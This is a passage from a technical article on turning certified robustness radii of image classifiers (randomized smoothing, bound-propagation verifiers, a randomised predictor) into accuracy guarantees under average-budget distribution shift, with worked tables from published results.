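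Using only the top class's probability causes a larger loss. Suppose the top class has a probability of 45% and no other class has more than 10%. The top class is well ahead, but the procedure abstains because 45% is below 1/2. The full theorem of Cohen and colleagues also uses an upper bound q on the runner-up's probability, and gives the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is 0.58σ here. Their procedure sets q to 1 − p because they found that most of the remaining probability usually goes to a single runner-up.

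*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares ways of bounding these probabilities on 500 ImageNet images. Bounding every class separately, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of classes, did well at large radii, while Clopper–Pearson did better at small ones. The paper proposes a new interval as a compromise between the two. For the conversion, I expect the best choice to depend mainly on performance at small radii.

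### Converting a published table

For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracies of 77% at radius 0, 61% at 0.25, 42% at 0.50, 25% at 0.75 and zero at 1.0. For scale, a change of size 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each. With the staircase rule, the best T is always one of the reported radii.

| T | Height of the last step | Area up to T | Bound at ε = 0.05 | Bound at ε = 0.10 | Bound at ε = 0.25 |
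|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 0.1525 | 41.0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 42% | 0.2575 | 41.5% | 31.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.3200 | 36.0% | 29.3% | 9.3% |
| Best T | | | 41.5% | 31.5% | 9.3% |
| Accuracy at fixed radius ε | | | at least 61% | at least 61% | 61% |

A classifier with 61% certified accuracy when each image can move by 0.25 thus has a guarantee of only 9.3% when images move by 0.25 on average. Part of this gap comes from the coarse table. The staircase gives each interval between reported radii the value at its right end. Using the value at the left end instead, and ending the curve at the cap, gives the highest guarantee that the full list of radii could produce, which is 59% at ε = 0.05 and 27% at ε = 0.25. Even this 27% is less than half of the 61%. The corrections for a finite test set and for wrong radii lower the staircase guarantee at ε = 0.05 by 2 points, to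 39.5%.

### Choosing the noise level

More noise makes larger radii possible, since they scale with σ, but it also hides more of the image and lowers accuracy. The same staircase calculation for all four noise levels in the CIFAR-10 table gives:

| | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without shift | 83% | 77% | 66% | 47% |
| Bound at ε = 0.05 | 40.0% | 41.5% | 39.0% | 27.7% |
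| Bound at ε = 0.10 | 20.0% | 31.5% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| Bound at ε = 0.25 | 0% | 9.3% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Accuracy at fixed radius 0.25 | 60% | 61% | 55% | 41% |

The best noise level rises with the budget, from 0.12 without a shift to 0.50 at ε = 0.25. Several of these levels lead by so little that a finer table could change which is best. At budgets of 0.05 and 0.10, however, σ = 1.00 is worse than σ = 0.25 whatever the shape of the curves between the published radii, because its accuracy at radius zero is too low.

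On ImageNet, the best choice of σ can depend on whether the budget applies to each image or on average. The best-known result of Cohen and colleagues is 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, compared with 38% for σ = 1.00. Under an average budget of 0.5, the order reverses: the staircase gives 7.2% for σ = 1.00, while σ = 0.25 could not exceed 6% even with the full list of radii. The correction for a test sample of 500 images is 8.3 points, which would reduce both guarantees to zero. At an average budget of ε = 0.05, the staircase gives 39% for σ = 0.25, or about 31% after the corrections.

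All of these classifiers use one noise level for every image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to remove this restriction. That could help the conversion if fragile images got less noise and robust ones more. The proof above needs σ to be constant throughout the certified ball, so a method that picks σ for each image must also show that its choice stays the same within that ball.

### Newer classifiers and other distances

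Smoothing can now do better than it did with the networks of 2019. Many recent methods put a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser estimates the noise incorrectly, so its output differs from the clean image, and the difference grows with σ. They trained the classifier on the noise patterns that caused it the most error, and claim the best certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

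A conversion of such results must start the curve from certified accuracy at radius zero rather than from clean accuracy. The two can even move in opposite directions, as in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), where taking five votes per input instead of one raised certified accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

The unit of distance needs the same care. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 75.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 3.0, measured on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices. This radius is an ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values. The table covers several noise levels, so its columns may belong to different classifiers, and a staircase that combines them might not describe any one classifier. A single column avoids this problem, and the one for radius 3.0 guarantees accuracy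 of at least 75.7% − ε/3.

| Shift budget ε, in ℓ1 distance | Converted bound | Accuracy at the same fixed radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.4% | at least 75.7% |
| 0.5 | 59.0% | at least 75.7% |

These guarantees cover much smaller shifts than those of 2019, although the numbers look far better. The ℓ1 result is strong only for shifts that alter a few colour values. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by one step out of 255 has an ℓ1 size of 12, four times the certified radius of 3.0, but an ℓ2 size of only 0.22. An ℓ1 radius of 3.0 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of just 0.054. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, the bound from this column is zero, compared with 41.5% for the 2019 classifier.

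### The cost of certifying and of running the classifier

Computing a radius took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. That comes to about 42 hours for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 15 hours for their 500 ImageNet images. The conversion needs radii only for a test sample, not for images that arrive after deployment, so this computation happens only once.

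Fewer draws may also be enough. With 1,000 draws and σ = 0.25, the cap is 0.62, still above the best T of 0.50 at ε = 0.05. The lower confidence bounds get looser, and the procedure abstains unless the candidate's share is above about 55%, but even with more draws, an image at that threshold would have a radius of only about 0.03. Adapting the number of draws to each image can also reduce the total. In tests in *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026), two such methods cut the average on CIFAR-10 from 10,000 draws to 5,883 and 7,281. If the counts determine when to stop, an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound loses its stated confidence, so a valid list needs a bound that holds at every sample size at once. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) instead trains a base classifier that needs less compute, and claims better results than classical smoothing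 with a fraction of the compute of diffusion models.

Running the classifier also takes repeated draws, though far fewer. With 100 draws, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 draws, it abstained on 1%. The conversion bound covers the exact majority vote, but a shift could move images to places where the vote is nearly tied and the program abstains much more often.

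A safety margin deals with this. The top class keeps a probability of at least 55% within a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.55)), by the formula from the proof. With σ = 0.25, the margin shortens every radius by 0.03 and lowers the staircase bound at ε = 0.05 from 41.5% to 40.2%. But a program that takes 5,000 draws per prediction would then almost never abstain or err on an image perturbed by less than its shortened radius.

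### Predicting the radius with a second network

Park and colleagues avoid sampling noise at deployment. They train a second network, the surrogate, to predict from the clean image how often the classifier would predict each class under noise. The surrogate can be overconfident, so they compare its predictions with sampled lower bounds on a separate calibration set and choose an offset at least as large as the excess for most of those images. For a new image, they subtract the offset from the surrogate's top probability and put the result into the usual radius formula.

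The guarantee is an average over images. For a new image from the same distribution as the calibration set, the radius is valid with a probability of at least 1 minus a chosen failure level. The conversion can use this guarantee by adding the failure level to the error. Park and colleagues warn that the calibration may fail if the inputs change after deployment, but this doesn't affect the conversion, which uses radii only for images from the original distribution. However, the guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration set, so an unlucky set can give an offset that fails more often than stated.

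The failure level in their main experiments is 25%, which would take 25 points off the accuracy bound. A stricter level needs a larger offset, and the offset limits the radius. The table below shows the trade-off for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25. The last column is an upper limit on the converted bound, calculated as if every image the surrogate classified correctly (70.26%) had the largest possible radius.

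| Failure level | Offset | Largest possible radius | Upper limit on the bound at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.51 | 35.5% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 41.7% |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 39.4% |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0% |

The certified accuracies that Park and colleagues report at radius zero can't replace a curve of certified accuracy against radius. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the offset at the 1% level is 0.76, so no adjusted probability can exceed 24%. No image can therefore have a positive radius, and certified accuracy should be zero by their own definition. They report 33.91%, the same as at every other level, which suggests that the figure is plain accuracy.

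Even with a good curve, the guarantee would apply to the majority-vote classifier, not the surrogate. A positive radius implies, at the stated confidence, that both predict the same label for the original image, but their predictions may differ once the image has changed. A user who wants the guarantee under shift therefore has to run the majority vote on every image.

The surrogate also does not save work in computing the bound. Generating its training data for CIFAR-10 took 500 million runs of the base classifier, with 10,000 draws for each of 50,000 images. Sampling the radii of all 10,000 test images directly, with the same number of draws per image, takes 100 million runs.

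## Radii from bound propagation and complete verifiers

Bound propagation and complete verification use the network's weights to certify the network itself, rather than a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. A user therefore runs the network only once to classify each image, and the radii have no failure probability from sampling. However, calculating the radii takes a great deal of computation for large networks.

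Most published radii of this kind use the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single input value. A ball of radius t around an image contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most t.

### Bounding the output layer by layer

A tiny network takes two numbers, a and b, and its two hidden neurons compute u = max(0, a + b) and v = max(0, a − b). Both neurons use ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and appears in most image classifiers. The margin is the correct class's score minus its rival's, here u − v, and the network classifies the input correctly if the margin is positive. For a = 1 and b = 0.5, u = 1.5 and v = 0.5, so the margin is 1.

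Suppose each number may change by up to 0.2. Then a lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and b between 0.3 and 0.7, so a + b is at least 1.1 and a − b is at most 0.9. The margin is therefore at least 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, so a few sums are enough to prove that the answer is right for every input in this range. This is interval bound propagation, the simplest version of the method.

At radius 0.3 the same calculation gives u ≥ 0.9 and v ≤ 1.1, so it only shows that the margin is at least −0.2. No input reaches −0.2, because the lowest u requires a = 0.7 and the highest v requires a = 1.3. Interval propagation bounds each neuron separately, so it ignores the fact that u and v depend on the same a.

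Linear bound propagation keeps most of it by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the inputs. At radius 0.3, a + b stays positive, so u = a + b exactly. The difference a − b runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and over that range the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, which gives v ≤ 0.917(a − b + 0.1). Subtracting this from u leaves

margin ≥ 0.083a + 1.917b − 0.092.

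The right side is smallest at a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, where it equals 0.35, so the network classifies every point in the ball correctly.

### Branching until there is a proof or a counterexample

At radius 0.45 the linear bound fails too, with a lower limit of −0.1. The looseness comes from the straight line above v, which is needed only because a − b can have either sign. A complete verifier removes it by splitting the ball into two parts:

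- Where a − b ≥ 0, v equals a − b, so the margin is (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b. Since b is at least 0.05, the margin is at least 0.1.
- Where a − b ≤ 0, v is zero, so the margin is a + b, which is at least 0.6.

Both parts are safe, so the whole ball is safe. At radius 0.55, b can fall to −0.05, which makes the formula 2b negative. For example, the input a = 1, b = −0.05 gives u = 0.95 and v = 1.05, so the network is wrong and the verifier has a counterexample.

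| Radius | Interval bound on the margin | Linear bound | Smallest margin, found by branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | −1.20 | −0.40 | −0.10 |

The true distance to failure is 0.5, where b reaches zero and the two scores tie. Interval bounds prove radii up to 0.25, linear bounds prove radii up to about 0.417, and branching proves any radius below 0.5.

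In a real network, thousands of neurons may change sign within the ball. Once a verifier fixes all their signs, the network is linear on that part of the ball and a bound can be exact, so the search must end. But n such neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. Bosman, Berger and colleagues note in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025) that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

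Tight bounds make the search much shorter because a verifier can drop a branch once its margin is provably positive. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, runs linear bound propagation on a GPU, adjusts the slopes of the bounding lines by gradient ascent, and uses the sign constraints from each split to tighten the bounds. It came first in the 2026 round of the field's annual contest (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

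### From yes-or-no answers to a radius

Each of these calculations checks a single radius, but the conversion bound requires the largest radius that a method can prove for each input. Binary search approximates this radius. In the toy network, a search between 0 and 0.9 first tests 0.45 and gets a proof. It then tests 0.675, 0.5625 and 0.506, and finds a counterexample each time. A fifth query, at 0.478, gives another proof. The certified radius is therefore 0.478, and the counterexample at 0.506 shows that the distance to failure is at most 0.506.

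The search also works with bound propagation alone, but a failed query then means only that the method couldn't prove robustness. *PROVEN* (2018) gives a radius of 0.02722 from an early bound-propagation method, Fast-Lin, on a network with two layers of 20 neurons. It raises this to 0.04394 by assuming that the perturbation is random and accepting a 0.01% chance of failure. The larger figure can't be used in the conversion, because a distribution shift may move every image to the rare point where the network fails. Only the worst-case radius is a lower bound on the distance to failure.

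A complete verifier can also run out of time or memory before it reaches an answer, which leaves no basis for choosing whether to try a larger or smaller radius next. Bosman and colleagues keep testing other radii and record the largest one proved robust below the smallest radius with a known counterexample. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.003, times out at 0.005 and 0.007, and finds a counterexample at 0.009, the recorded radius is 0.003. If no query produces a proof, the radius used in the conversion is zero, even if the network is very robust at that input.

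They test several radii in parallel to lose less time on slow queries. When two queries run at once, the program can cancel the one at the smaller radius if it proves robustness at the larger radius, or cancel the one at the larger radius if it finds a counterexample at the smaller radius. Running two at once took 11.8 queries per image on average. Running eight at once shortened the wait from 1.9 to 1.2 hours per image but doubled the total computing time. All settings led to the same radii.

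Much of this search is unnecessary for the conversion. How far a radius exceeds the threshold T doesn't affect the bound, so a user who has chosen T can start with a single query at T for every image. Only the images that fail this query need a search, and only below T.

### Radii from a Lipschitz constant

Some networks make the search unnecessary. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of movement in the input, then an input with margin m can't fail within a distance of m/L. In the toy network, the margin never changes by more than 2 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, which gives a radius of 1/2, the exact distance to failure. For a deep network, the best L is hard to compute, and the usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants. In ℓ∞ distance, each layer of the toy network has constant 2, so the product is 4 and the radius falls to 0.25.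 In ℓ2 distance, each layer has constant √2, so the product is 2, which is also the best constant for the whole network. Designers of Lipschitz-constrained networks exploit this by building layers whose ℓ2 constants multiply to a small known number. Every correctly classified input then gets a positive radius from a single run of the network, without timeouts, and a user can compute the whole certified accuracy curve for a large test set. The constraint also limits which functions the network can learn, which can reduce accuracy.

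### Measured distributions of radii

Bosman and colleagues measured a radius for every input and call the resulting distribution a robustness distribution. They used 12 fully connected ReLU networks with standard training on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The networks' test accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and excluded those it misclassified, leaving 2,301 network-image pairs. They searched for each radius among 200 values from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002, and gave a branch-and-bound verifier up to one hour per query.

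All 2,301 pairs got a radius, and in only 61 of them did failed queries leave a gap between that radius and the nearest counterexample. On the test images, the average radius ranged from 0.027 for the weakest network to 0.068 for the strongest, or about 7 to 17 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The smallest radius for each network was between 0.001 and 0.011.

In a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the measured radii of 11 of the 12 networks were compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. Under this distribution, many inputs have small radii and a few have very large ones. J. Liu and colleagues had earlier described the approximate radii of some networks as normally distributed. The evidence for the log-normal shape is thin, since a sample of 100 images can reveal only large departures from it. When Bosman and colleagues tried 400 further images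 on five of the networks, the log-normal fit no longer passed the test. They attributed this to the test being too strict for large, discrete samples, but a larger sample also makes a real departure easier to detect. The fit also failed for most of the MNIST networks they trained to resist attacks. A user of the conversion bound should therefore work from the measured radii, because a fitted curve could be wrong about the smallest radii, where the bound is most sensitive, even if it fits well elsewhere.

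Each network also needs its own list of radii. On the test images, the rank correlation between two networks' radii for the same images averaged 0.39, and for one pair it was as low as 0.13. Radii also vary by class. In related experiments on MNIST, Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between the distributions for different digits in most cases. Computing a separate guarantee for each class, to allow for a changing mix of classes, therefore requires a separate list for each class.

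### Converting a measured distribution

Bosman and colleagues give enough points on the curve to build a staircase for two of the 12 networks, though only for training images. The larger network, relu_4_1024, has about 3,000 neurons and classified 93 of the 100 images correctly. All 93 had a radius of at least 0.005, 93% of them had at least 0.012, and 66% had at least 0.04. The smaller network, net, has about 1,000 neurons and classified 99 images correctly. All 99 had a radius of at least 0.013, but only 49% of them had at least 0.04.

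Multiplying by the share of correct answers, so that misclassified images count as zeros, gives these approximate results:

| Shift budget ε, in ℓ∞ distance | Converted bound, relu_4_1024 | Converted bound, net | Accuracy at fixed radius ε, relu_4_1024 | Accuracy at fixed radius ε, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 81% | 91% | 93% | 99% |
| 0.005 | 57% | 61% | 93% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 45% | 40% | at least 86% | 99% |
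| 0.02 | 20% | 15% | at least 61% | at least 48% |

As with the smoothed classifiers, the guarantee under an average budget is far below the accuracy at a fixed radius of the same size. For the network, the gap comes from the half of its correctly classified images with radii between 0.013 and 0.04.

Which network has the stronger guarantee depends on the budget, and this is not an artifact of coarse data. At ε = 0.001, the guarantee is 91% for net, while even the full list of radii could not raise the guarantee for relu_4_1024 above about 86%. Each guarantee reaches zero when the budget equals the network's average radius, which over all 100 images is about 0.042 for net and 0.068 for relu_4_1024. Between these two budgets, only relu_4_1024 still has a guarantee above zero.

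These figures are for 100 training images. With 100 test images instead, the sampling correction would lower every bound in the table by 18.6 points, or by 5.9 points with 1,000 test images. Each image took an average of about 3.5 hours of processor time, so 1,000 images would need about 3,500 hours per network. Smoothing needs far less computation for samples of that size.

The shift budget in the table is measured in ℓ∞ and can't be compared with the ℓ2 budgets of the smoothed classifiers. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.01 has an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 0.28, while changing one pixel by 0.28 has a size of 0.28 in both. As with the ℓ1 radii of the previous section, converting from one distance to the other usually weakens the guarantee a lot. An ℓ2 radius of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0045, just over one step out of 255, and an ℓ∞ radius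 of 0.04 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.04 in general. The choice between the two methods therefore depends first on which kind of shift a user expects, since ℓ∞ is better suited to small changes to every pixel and ℓ2 to larger changes confined to a few pixels.

### Where verifiers reach their limits

Training a network to resist attacks increases its radii but slows verification. Bosman and colleagues retrained the weakest of the 12 networks on images attacked with projected gradient descent, a standard method that improves a perturbation in small steps. The network's average radius on test images rose from about 0.03 to 0.27, and the number of timeouts rose from 3 to 178. Failed queries now affected 35% of the test images, but the average gap between the proved radius and the nearest counterexample was still only 0.003, so the timeouts hardly weaken the conversion bound.

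Unanswered verifier queries can make the guarantee useless on colour images. A fully connected CIFAR-10 network, also trained on attacked images, classified 35 of the 100 test images correctly, but the verifier didn't answer any queries for 18 of those. The 17 solved images have an average radius of 0.036. The conversion has to count the 18 unsolved images and the 65 misclassified ones as zeros, which lowers the average to 0.006, and any shift budget above that gives a guarantee of zero. Dropping the unsolved images would make the bound invalid, because nothing shows that they are as robust as the solved ones.

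The results for convolutional networks on German traffic signs were worse still. One of these networks was 92.7% accurate after ordinary training, yet the verifier proved almost no positive radius for it. The verifier logged 564 errors and no timeouts for this network on graphics cards with 11 GB of memory, so better hardware or software might recover some radii. The gain would be small, because the counterexamples lay at an average distance of about 0.016, or four steps out of 255, and the average distance to failure can't be larger than that. Even a perfect verifier would leave this network without a guarantee for any shift budget above 0.016.

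The 2026 competition shows what tool developers now regard as a challenge. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers ran them on rented machines of equal cost. For image classifiers, each task covers one image and one radius. The table gives the sizes of some of the networks entered, but a network's inclusion doesn't mean that the tools solved its tasks.

| Task set | Parameters per network | Input values | Tasks | Average time limit per task |
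|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | about 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | about 100 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | about 100 seconds |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

The vision transformers are tiny compared with those used in practice, and VGGNet16, the only full-size image classifier here, has only 18 tasks. With time limits like those for CIFAR-100, computing a list of radii is feasible if the tools can settle most queries. At 12 queries per image, 1,000 test images would take at most about 330 hours on one machine. Networks with billions of parameters are too large for these tools, as Bosman and colleagues also point out.

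A user who builds such a list should check what counts as a proof in each tool. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for failures by sampling and reports that a property holds if its estimated output range contains none. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, so they can't support a certified radius. Another entrant, NNV, has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

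Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but networks run with a limited number of digits. Until this year, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the task's limits by a small tolerance, so both a proof of a property and a refutation of it could count as correct. The organisers now check the input against the exact limits. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on inputs very close to a boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network. For a list of radii, it is safer to require that the proved margin exceed the possible rounding error, rather than zero.

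### A power grid with a known distance to failure

In one example from power engineering, a formula gives the exact distance to failure. Zhang and Chen, who use certified radii as a design constraint in the Wasserstein formula, tested their radius on a grid with two nodes and one line. The line carries 0.6 units of power, and the grid becomes unstable at 0.602. One unit of forecast error, measured in their weighted ℓ1 distance, changes the flow by at most 0.05 units. The distance to the nearest failure is therefore 0.002/0.05 = 0.04.

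Their method encloses all the states that the grid can reach under forecast errors of a given size and checks that each satisfies a stability condition, without using this formula. The certified radius was 0.03993, or 99.8% of the true distance. In simulations, small disturbances died out just inside the boundary and grew just outside it, which confirmed its location. If all radii in a list fell short of the true distances by the same proportion, the largest shift covered at a given error rate would shrink by only 0.2%.

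This is much tighter than interval propagation on the two-neuron network, where the radius was half the distance. But the test is easy. The method's main approximation bounds the curvature of the power-flow equations, and its error shrinks roughly with the square of the radius, so the error is small for a data point this close to failure. Such points do matter most for the Wasserstein condition. The radii could still be looser on a larger grid, because the method would have to bound many more interactions. Zhang and Chen report no test on a larger grid and no end-to-end risk result, such as the failure rate of a schedule optimised with these radii.

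## Certifying a randomised predictor without individual radii

Every guarantee so far starts from a list of certified radii and weakens when many of them are tiny. *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee that needs no such list and depends on the data only through a single measured number. The paper is the conference version of the 2022 work on certifying accuracy under distribution shift.

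The guarantee applies to a randomised predictor, which adds one random noise sample to its input and returns the base network's answer for the noisy copy. The predictor may label the same photograph "cat" on one run and "dog" on the next, so it has no fixed failure set. Each labelled input has a success probability p, the chance that the base network classifies its noisy copy correctly. The predictor's accuracy is the average of p over all inputs.

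### The theorem and its proof

Let S(x) be the distribution of noisy copies of an input x. The theorem needs a function ψ that limits how different these distributions can be for two inputs at a given distance:

TV(S(x₁), S(x₂)) ≤ ψ(distance between x₁ and x₂).

Here TV is the total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The function ψ must never decrease, and it must be concave, which means that its slope never rises. Theorem 1 then states that for every distribution within the shift budget ε,

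|accuracy after the shift − accuracy before it| ≤ ψ(ε).

The old and new data may have no images in common, but adding noise to two similar images produces overlapping distributions, so the total variation distance between them is small.

1. **Pair the inputs.** The cheapest transport plan pairs each original input z with a shifted input z′, at an average distance of at most ε. Both have the same label, since a change of label has infinite cost. The change in accuracy is the average of p(z) − p(z′) over these pairs.
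2. **Compare the two inputs in a pair.** The base network gives the correct label on some region of the input space, and p(z) is the probability that a noisy copy of z lands in that region. For z′ the region is the same. The two probabilities therefore differ by at most the total variation between the clouds, which is at most ψ of the distance from z to z′.
3. **Average over the pairs.** For a concave function, the average of ψ(distance) is at most ψ(average distance), by Jensen's inequality. Since ψ never decreases, this is at most ψ(ε).

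The third step removes the need for individual radii. Against a list of radii, an adversary gains by concentrating the budget on a few fragile inputs. A concave ψ puts a ceiling on the loss that is highest when every input moves equally far, so concentrating the budget can't push the loss above ψ(ε). (One sentence in the conference paper calls ψ convex, but the proof requires a concave function.)

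The second step was already known for single inputs. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) uses it to show that a majority vote does not change as long as the total variation is small compared with the winning class's lead. The theorem makes no assumption about the base network, whereas earlier Wasserstein bounds required a limit on how fast the network's output can change. It also holds for any score between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between a predicted and a true region in an image.

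For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and ℓ2 distance, ψ has a simple formula. The event that best separates two clouds at distance t is everything on one side of the flat boundary halfway between their centres. One cloud puts a probability of Φ(t/2σ) on that side and the other puts Φ(−t/2σ), so

ψ(t) = 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1 = erf(t/(2√2σ)).

| Shift budget ε | Largest loss, σ = 0.25 | Largest loss, σ = 0.5 | Largest loss, σ = 1.0 |
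|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9 points | 8.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 0.25 | 38.3 points | 19.7 points | 9.9 points |
| 0.5 | 68.3 points | 38.3 points | 19.7 points |

Doubling the noise roughly halves the loss for small shifts, but it also lowers the accuracy from which the user subtracts the loss.

### Computing the guarantee

To certify a predictor, a program draws labelled inputs from the original distribution, adds one draw of noise to each, and counts the correct answers. It then computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the accuracy and subtracts ψ(ε), using the same count for every shift budget. Certifying with 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took Kumar and colleagues about 25 seconds per model. Computing the 2019 list of CIFAR-10 radii took about 42 hours.

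The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so a sample of 100,000 noisy test images has to use each original about ten times. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes independent draws from the data distribution, and several noisy copies of one image are not independent. Using each image once is safer. At an accuracy of about 66%, the confidence correction is then about 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 points for 100,000 independent images.

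A randomised predictor also takes little compute to use, since it runs the base network only once per image, and it never abstains. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time needed for prediction and certification as the main weakness of randomised smoothing.

### Why small radii do less damage

Suppose σ = 0.5 and an input has a success probability of 0.52. The majority-vote classifier gets it right, with a certified radius of only 0.025. A move just beyond that radius may flip the vote, which drops the classifier's accuracy on that input from 1 to 0. A move of 0.025 lowers the randomised predictor's success probability from 0.52 to 0.50 at worst.

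If a tenth of all inputs are like this one, a shift budget of 0.0025 is enough to lower the majority vote's guarantee by ten points, but it lowers the randomised predictor's by at most 0.2 points. Against the majority vote, an adversary gains 1/r per unit of distance by attacking an input with radius r, which is 40 for this input and grows without limit as r shrinks. Against the randomised predictor, the gain per unit of distance can't exceed about 0.4/σ, or 0.8 here, however small r is.

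This protection usually lowers accuracy on unshifted data. An input with p = 0.52 counts as 0.52 of a correct answer instead of a whole one, and an input with p = 0.95 loses 0.05. Inputs on which the vote is wrong offset some of this loss, since their success probability is often above zero. But in a good classifier most inputs have p above one half, so voting helps more inputs than it hurts.

The CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues allow a comparison on the same base network. A certified radius of r implies a success probability of at least Φ(r/σ). With σ = 0.25, their curve therefore divides the images as follows:

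| Certified radius | Share of images | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| wrong or abstained | 23% | at least 0 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 16% | at least 50% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 19% | at least 84.1% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 17% | at least 97.7% |
| 0.75 or more | 25% | at least 99.9% |

The average success probability is thus at least 65.6%, compared with 77% for the majority vote. Subtracting ψ(ε) gives the last column below. The figures exclude the sampling corrections, which are at most about two points.

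| Shift budget ε | Majority vote, from the published curve | Majority vote, highest possible with the full list of radii | Randomised predictor, Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 77% | 65.6% |
| 0.05 | 41.5% | 59% | 57.6% |
| 0.10 | 31.5% | 49.0% | 49.7% |
| 0.25 | 9.3% | 27% | 27.3% |

At budgets of 0.10 and 0.25, the randomised predictor's guarantee is slightly higher than the best the majority vote could achieve with any list of radii consistent with the published curve. The comparison is cautious because the last column uses the lowest success probability in each group. Counting correct answers directly would almost certainly give a higher figure. At 0.05, the published curve isn't enough to determine which guarantee is better.

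### Living with random answers

The predictor's randomness helps an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. The theorem offers little protection against this because it limits the error rate over single submissions. If the predictor classifies an image correctly with probability 95%, ten submissions have about a 40% chance of producing at least one error.

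The noise must also be unpredictable. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, warn that an adversary can break their related one-draw guarantee if the noise is fixed. The same is true here, because if an attacker knows which noise the program will add, the noisy copy is another input to an ordinary network, and the attacker can choose a change that makes that copy fail. A program that reuses one stored noise pattern for every image therefore has no guarantee against an attacker who discovers the pattern.

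A user could reduce the randomness by taking several draws and returning the most common answer. The theorem still applies, but more can be inferred about the original input's position from the noisy copies together, so the total variation is larger. For Gaussian noise, taking n independent draws has the same effect as multiplying the distance by √n, so the loss is at most ψ(√n ε). With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this limit rises from 8.0 points for one draw to 17.7 for five and 68.3 for 100. With many draws, the conversion bound based on radii is better.

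### A sharper bound that keeps each input's probability

Theorem 1 treats every input as if it had the worst-case success probability. Moving an input by t can lower its success probability p by ψ(t) only if p = Φ(t/2σ), in which case p may fall to 1 − p. For any other p, the largest possible drop is smaller. With σ = 0.25, a move of 0.1 can lower a success probability of 0.999 by only about 0.3 percentage points, while ψ(0.1) is 15.9 points.

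The following bound uses the individual probabilities. It is a derivation from known results, not a theorem taken from a publication. By the argument behind the smoothing radius, an input with success probability p keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ) after a move of t. As in the derivation of the conversion bound, let an adversary pay a price λ per unit of distance. For a pair of inputs z and z′ at distance c,

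p(z′) + λc ≥ min over t ≥ 0 of { Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(z)) − t/σ) + λt },

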